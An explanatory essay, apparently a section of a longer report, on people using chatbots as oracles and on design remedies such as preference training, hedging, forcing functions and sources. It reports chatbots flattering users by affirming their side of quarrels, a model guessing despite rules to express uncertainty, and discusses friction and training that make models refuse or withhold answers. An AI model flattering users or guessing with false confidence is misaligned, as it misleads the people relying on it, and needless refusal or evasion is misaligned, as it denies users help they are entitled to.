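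One reply is that AI has since made discoveries that people have checked, and a hypothesis is no worse for having come from a machine. This addresses the risk of false results, but Messeri and Crockett's warning applies to true ones too. KIberblick noted that nobody yet understood the Riemann proof when the Lean community certified it. *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (Angjelin Hila, Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) treats Lean-certified AI proofs as the sharpest case of reliably true knowledge that people can use without understanding it.

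Schliesser discusses the view of Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, that the slow process of discovery is valuable in itself. People who search for a proof also learn which methods work and how different parts of mathematics are connected, even when they reach dead ends. An AI that supplies only the answer leaves mathematicians without that knowledge.

The loss may be temporary. Five days after the first release, a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared, less than half a per cent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People can at least begin to study the shorter code, though it isn't an explanation.

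The proof is also an odd example of the illusion that Messeri and Crockett describe, because a file of 17 million lines is unlikely to make readers think they understand it. A clear two-page summary of 3,000 papers is more likely to do so. Scientists may therefore need to be more careful with the AI answers that are easiest to read.

### Questions with no answer key

None of these tests would work for someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner, but personal decisions like this often have factual parts. Someone wondering whether to do a PhD can reasonably rely on a well-sourced answer about how many graduates find academic jobs, but the chatbot cannot look up how much she would mind five years of low pay.

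In *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann similarly argues that scientists have no special authority to say what people should do, because their facts don't imply particular actions. An AI that knew every relevant fact would have the same limitation.

Questions about other people's feelings have answers, but an AI is often the wrong source for them. If a user asks whether a text message means that her friend is upset, the friend knows the answer but hasn't made it public, so it makes more sense to ask the friend.

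Philosophers disagree about whether to defer even to a wise human on moral questions. Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people should seek moral understanding as well as true moral beliefs. Someone who relies only on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong may be right, but she can't explain why it is wrong or apply the reason to a new case. David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that refusing to defer can be self-indulgent. If another person is more likely to be right, someone who insists on her own judgement runs a greater risk of wronging others.

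Enoch's argument could apply to an AI only if people had a way to tell that it was more morally reliable than they were. Ask Delphi's high rate of agreement with human judges wouldn't establish this, because common moral opinions have sometimes been terrible. A user could judge the system by the reasons it gives, but then she would be weighing those reasons herself rather than deferring.

A chatbot also usually hears only one side of a quarrel. Tappin discusses a study in *Science* that found chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. After talking about a real conflict with a flattering chatbot, people were surer they were right and less willing to apologise than people who had used an unflattering one. Tappin objects that the humans in the 49% comparison were mostly strangers on the internet, and that in one experiment the unflattering chatbot had instructions to treat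 the user as in the wrong. A user's friends might flatter her as much as a chatbot does. If so, she loses little by asking the chatbot instead, but she still has no good reason to believe its verdict.

She can at least reverse the terms, as the Azande did with their second chicken, by starting a new conversation and describing the quarrel as the other person would. If the chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story, she can't use its verdict to judge who was right. If it gives the same verdict both times, it has been consistent, but she wrote both accounts and may have been unfair in each.

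## What can designers do to discourage oracle use?

A user can test a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel by telling the story again from the other side, but few people will do that every time they want advice. Designers could build some of that caution into the product. Several remedies that researchers have tried reduce over-reliance, but many also make the product slower, less pleasant or less useful when the AI is right. Most of the tests use puzzles and factual questions because researchers can score the answers. There is much less evidence about the personal questions people bring to an oracle.

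### Giving fewer verdicts

Designers can discourage oracle use most directly by changing how the system answers. Suppose someone writes, "I have a job offer. Should I take it or stay where I am?" These two invented replies use the same information.

| Oracular reply | Non-oracular reply |
|---|---|
| "Take it. The pay is better and you have outgrown your present job. Give notice on Monday." | "The offer pays more, but you said you would miss your team. Which would bother you more a year from now? It may also be worth asking why the last person left the new job." |

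The second reply still helps, because it identifies the conflict in what the user wrote and suggests a fact worth finding. But a lazy "It depends on your priorities" would also count as non-oracular, so giving fewer verdicts doesn't necessarily make a model better.

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways to make replies less oracular. One was to add a sentence to the user's message saying that the user wanted to figure the matter out alone, get a fast answer, or build lasting understanding. They tried this on three commercial models and four smaller open ones. Saying that the user wanted to figure the matter out alone reduced oracular replies, and saying that the user wanted a fast answer increased them. The goal of lasting understanding had a smaller and less consistent effect.

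This method doesn't require retraining the model, but someone has to know what the user wants. When the researchers let the models choose among the three goals, the commercial models selected a fast answer as the user's goal 47% to 58% of the time, while the open models did so at most 8% of the time. A vaguer instruction to consider the user's long-term goals made no significant difference.

The other method, preference training, changes the model itself. Cheng and colleagues used a version called direct preference optimization.

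1. They collected 6,821 messages to which a chatbot had given an oracular reply.
2. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracular reply to each message.
3. They paired the two replies and marked the new one as preferred.
4. They adjusted the model's internal numbers, over three passes through the pairs, to make the preferred replies more likely and the original ones less likely.

For each pair, the training tries to reduce this quantity:

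loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

In the formula, w is the preferred reply and l is the other one. π is the probability that the model now gives a reply, π₀ is the probability before training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β, which was 0.1, controls how far the model can move from its original behaviour. When training starts, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred reply ten times as likely as before and the other a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. The model learns the difference from thousands of examples, so nobody has to write it a definition of an oracular reply.

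Preference training reduced oracular replies about as much as stating the user's goal did. The researchers could try it only on the four open models, because the other models' weights aren't public. Gemini wrote the preferred replies and also judged the results, so the trained models may have learned to produce the kind of writing Gemini rates highly, as well as to be less oracular. However, Gemini's judgments agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators.

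The models that became least oracular also scored lowest on an automated measure of quality. Cheng and colleagues think this is partly a fault in the measure, which rewards immediate help and penalizes clarifying questions. That is plausible, but some of the replies may have been worse.

People's own preferences were more evenly split. The researchers showed 198 people pairs of replies, one from the original model and one from the retrained model. People asked which they preferred chose the less oracular reply 46% of the time. Others, asked which they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves, chose it 53.1% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split. A company might therefore lose little if its model gave fewer verdicts. But the comparison included only pairs in which the training had worked, and nobody checked whether the less oracular replies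 led people to think for themselves or to ask different questions later.

Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. In the WildChat logs, GPT-4's replies were more often oracular than those of the older GPT-3.5. When Cheng and colleagues sent several newer models the same messages, GPT-5.5 gave the most oracular replies.

### Sounding less sure

Designers can also have a model give its verdict with a warning that it might be wrong. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. In experiments from the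 same period, Steyvers and colleagues also found that people take an AI's expressions of doubt into account.

Later tests have been less encouraging. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) found in *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* that people trusted a model most and performed best with it when it expressed a medium amount of uncertainty, so heavy hedging may lose some of the benefit. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared three remedies with 400 people who answered logic questions or estimated quantities in pictures. The remedies were highlighting the uncertain parts of the AI's answer, adding a disclaimer, and giving the AI's reasoning without its final answer. They reduced over-reliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected more good advice.

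Hedging helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model hedges more often on its wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and adds "I'm not sure" to 20 answers at random. On average, 4 of those 20 will be wrong, which is the same error rate as in the other 80, so users can't use the phrase to decide which answers to doubt. The same number of hedges would be very useful if most of them were on wrong answers.

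Researchers have therefore tried to train models to recognise what they don't know. In a method called *R-Tuning* (2024), Hanning Zhang and colleagues first gave a model questions with known answers. They labelled the ones it got right as "sure" and the ones it got wrong as "unsure", and then trained it on the labelled examples. Damani and colleagues (2025) changed the scoring instead, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and it receives

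reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30%, it earns 0.09 on average. If it reports 90%, it loses 0.27. The best policy is to find the answer most likely to be right and then report its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues found that this made the model's stated confidence much more accurate without making it answer fewer questions correctly.

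This kind of training can make a model refuse questions it could have answered. It also requires known correct answers, which don't exist for questions such as whether to take a job. A confidence percentage would mean little for such questions, but the model's answer could still include what information is missing. "I have only heard your side of this" would be true of most quarrels people describe to chatbots, and it would give them a specific reason to hesitate.

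### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design step that makes users think before they accept an AI's answer. Liao and Sundar's compulsory verification button is one example. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist can interrupt an expert who is about to act out of habit.

The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). It asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to choose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they pressed a button. Others got the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with the explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that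 reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, so they may be less effective for the users who most need help.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on longer work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. For each task, an AI supplied a step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and the fourth just pressed "Proceed".

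People who had looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who had answered the "what if" question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in over-reliance. The experiment suggests that asking about assumptions works better than asking "what if", but it doesn't show that either question works better than no question.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In that analysis, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high in the assumptions group as among people with no question, although the assumptions group's unadjusted accuracy was higher. It also found that people were more accurate on tasks with errors, while the raw figures showed the opposite. Both discrepancies could have arisen because the analysis counted inaccurate answers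 as accurate and vice versa.

Dropout may also have made the groups differ. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started nearly equal in size, but 60 people finished in the group with no question and only 45 in the assumptions group. If impatient people were more likely to give up when they had to answer questions, those who remained would have been more careful anyway.

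The questions didn't noticeably increase the overall workload, and there was no sign that they made people reject good drafts. People rated the two questions together as the most helpful, although the combination didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. A company that kept whichever version its users rated highest could therefore easily choose a less effective one. In separate interviews with 12 people, several liked the "what if" question because it made them think harder, while another said it "interrupted my thought process".

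Designers can also have an AI phrase its explanations as questions. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether claims followed logically from the reasons given for them. An ordinary explanation might state that a politician's popularity doesn't prove that her policy works, while the question version would ask, "If a politician is popular, does it follow that her policy works?" People judged the claims more accurately with the questions than with the explanations or without help. But the flaw was always in the text in front of them. Asking a patient whether a drug is safe with grapefruit juice wouldn't help if the patient has no way of knowing.

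For personal decisions, asking for the user's own reasoning first might be a more promising design. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts et al., 2025) compared two assistants for investment decisions. One recommended investments, and the other asked people to write down their reasoning and then built on it. The second fitted better with how people were thinking and led to slightly better results, but the first took less effort and gave them more new ideas. The study had only 21 participants, so these findings should be tested in a larger one.

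### Sources and second opinions

Designers can show sources so that users can check the AI's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested the effect of sources with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation also made people more careful.

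But sources help only if they support the answer or if users open them, and the citation audits by Seo and colleagues suggest that neither always happens. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026), Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues warn that references may strengthen the impression that the AI has already done the checking. They prefer designs like Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents the user has uploaded and places its citations beside the text. The user has chosen these sources and may already know some of them.

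Designers can also show several answers. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024), written at IBM, recommends this because a generative model can produce different results from the same request. The main aim is to help users find a result that suits them, but several answers can also reveal how uncertain a model is. In *One vs. Many* (2024), Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages on a subject. When the passages disagreed, people thought less of the AI but understood the information better. The benefit was greatest with two passages, perhaps because comparing three took too much effort.

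Several answers can also mislead if they aren't independent. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues cite an experiment in which models from different companies, asked for a metaphor about time, all gave one of the same two. If three chatbots agree that someone should leave her job, she may think she has three independent opinions, even though the models learned similar habits from similar text. A designer can instead ask one model for the best case on each side, which at least ensures that the answers differ. That would suit a question about a career, but not one about whether vaccines cause autism, where it would make a settled matter look open.

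### Names, notices and the chat window

Designers can easily change a product's name or description, but there is little evidence that this would do much to discourage oracle use. Chen and colleagues' videos changed how people thought about language models without changing how often they accepted a model's answers overall. AI2 replaced "Delphi says" with "Delphi speculates", but it didn't test whether visitors then gave the verdicts less weight.

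A more specific option is to limit first-person language. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,165 people in which a system called itself either "I" or "the system". Its information seemed more accurate and less risky when it used "I", but only for one of the topics tested. Removing "I" could also backfire, since "I'm not sure" worked better than "It's not clear" in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Designers might do best to keep "I" for admissions of doubt.

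The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes appears beside every answer, so it can't show which ones to doubt. Liao and Sundar found that a warning icon alone didn't reduce trust, and the disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested didn't clearly improve people's ability to separate good advice from bad. A notice that gives a success rate may work better. In the experiment with the poor AI adviser, people's performance recovered after they learned that it had been right only one time in five. Companies could publish success rates for particular kinds of question, though a chatbot would then have to classify each question it received.

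Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is the chat window. A chatbot gives one reply where a search engine would list several sources. It also follows the conventions of cooperative conversation, in which people answer each other and move on, so it doesn't occur to users to dispute the last reply. Many chatbots end their replies by offering a choice of next steps, which gives users a sense of control but treats the answer as settled.

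The researchers would like to see more tools with sliders, simulations and editable rules. Someone planning for retirement could move a slider for the age at which she stops work and see how long her savings would last. She would learn which assumptions matter most and could spot a wrong one more easily than in a paragraph of advice. The researchers accept that chat benefits language learners, some people with disabilities and others who find ordinary software difficult, but they object to making it the default for everything.

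Their case rests on argument rather than experiment, and some of the evidence points to causes other than chat. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people stopped saying "I don't know" even though the AI's answer appeared beside the question, with no conversation. Sliders also seem ill-suited to a question like whether to forgive a brother. Tools like these could take over many factual and financial questions, but people would probably still take the most personal ones to chat.

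### Showing people their own habits

These remedies all change the product, but designers can also try to change what users know about it or about themselves. In Cheng and colleagues' study, 52 people saw a report with charts of their own chat histories. Afterward, 19 of them said they meant to use AI less as an oracle, though nobody checked whether they did. Participants agreed strongly that they had learned something from the report (an average of 6.1 out of 7), but agreed less that it had made them think more carefully about how they use AI (4.8). One participant saw a need to use AI less but called using it "kind of unavoidable" because of work.

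A usage report also requires someone to analyse very private messages. A chatbot company already holds these messages, so it could produce the report more easily, but it would have little commercial reason to tell customers that they rely on its chatbot too much.

Teaching people about AI is the other common proposal. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short lesson in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Some high school students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well. Students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, they followed 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Students who had read the text didn't follow significantly fewer of these, but they ignored more of the correct suggestions. General warnings may make people more suspicious of AI without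 helping them recognise its mistakes.

Knowledge of the subject might help more, since it lets people recognise errors. But someone who often catches a chatbot's mistakes in her own field may still trust it in fields she doesn't know, which Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues call "Gell-Mann amnesia". A lawyer who has seen a chatbot invent a court case has good evidence of how it behaves when it lacks an answer, and she should remember that when she asks it a medical question.

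### What the developers' rules say

The leading companies now publish rules for how their models should behave, including rules on reliance and uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage them to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should just supply it unless they have said they want to improve their own skills.

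This is a sensible test, and it doesn't forbid verdicts. It would probably allow most requests that Cheng and colleagues count as oracle use, because many people would still be happy to let an AI plan their evening after thinking about it. But Claude has to apply the test during the conversation, usually before the person has reflected. The 19 people who decided to cut down did so only after seeing years of their own messages.

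The constitution also warns against paternalism and moralizing, which it describes as disrespectful. The Decoder quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells Claude to regard users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Anthropic also asks Claude to be "calibrated", meaning that its confidence should match the evidence. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, lists calibration among the document's requirements for honesty, alongside being truthful and non-manipulative.

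OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, in the first version, from 2024, OpenAI already instructed models to express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions when necessary and not try to change anyone's mind. OpenAI also ranked the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, a model that expects to be wrong should decline to answer, whereas most tests of language models reward guessing.

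Later versions give users considerable control. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, explains that users and developers can override most of the guidelines. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, these include the instruction to express uncertainty, so a user who finds hedging tiresome can ask ChatGPT to stop. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, still lists respect for user freedom among the document's purposes. This approach protects people's autonomy by letting them have what they ask for. But Cheng and colleagues worry about autonomy in another sense, people's ability to form their own judgments, which getting what they ask for can weaken.

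Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI has told its models to express uncertainty since 2024, but in Artificial Analysis's tests GPT-6.2 Astra still guessed more than half the time when it couldn't answer correctly. Rules like these still let outsiders test a model against what its developer promised.

### When friction gets in the way

A parent whose baby has a high fever at three in the morning needs to know whether to go to hospital, and a chatbot that replied with questions for reflection could do harm. Many less urgent requests also call for a direct answer, because people have limited time and energy. Someone who lets an AI choose her dinner may be saving her attention for a decision she cares about. Friction is also a bigger problem for people with fewer alternatives, since a user with a doctor in the family can phone that relative if the chatbot is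 evasive.

Supporters of friction can reply that the present design isn't neutral either. A company that trains a model to answer "Should I take the job?" with "Take it" has made a choice on the user's behalf, and the user may not have noticed that another kind of answer was possible. This is a good reason to offer the alternative, but it doesn't justify withholding a verdict from people who know they want one.

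The risk of under-reliance also grows as models improve. Suppose a warning leads users to reject 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right answers they would otherwise have accepted.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Errors avoided per 100 answers | Right answers lost per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 6 |
| 90% | 3 | 9 |
| 98% | 0.6 | 9.8 |

With the weakest model, the warning prevents twice as many mistakes as it causes. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the warning is worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. At 98%, it would have to do more than 16 times as much harm. That could easily be true of drug doses, but not of film recommendations. Designers who tested a warning on an old model therefore can't assume it still helps. A warning that appears only when the stakes are high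 or the model's confidence is low will usually do better than one that appears every time.

These figures don't apply to decisions without a right answer, where the drawbacks of friction are mainly delay and annoyance. A little friction might be enough. Before giving its view on a job offer, a chatbot could ask the user which way she is leaning and why, and then answer her question. She would still get a verdict, but she could compare it with her own view.

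Users could also choose how much friction they want, but people tend to want a verdict most when they are least able to judge one. One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study, for example, asked AI to make decisions mainly when she was stressed. A setting chosen in advance might suit someone like her, because she could decide while calm how the chatbot should treat her in a crisis, and could still change her mind then.
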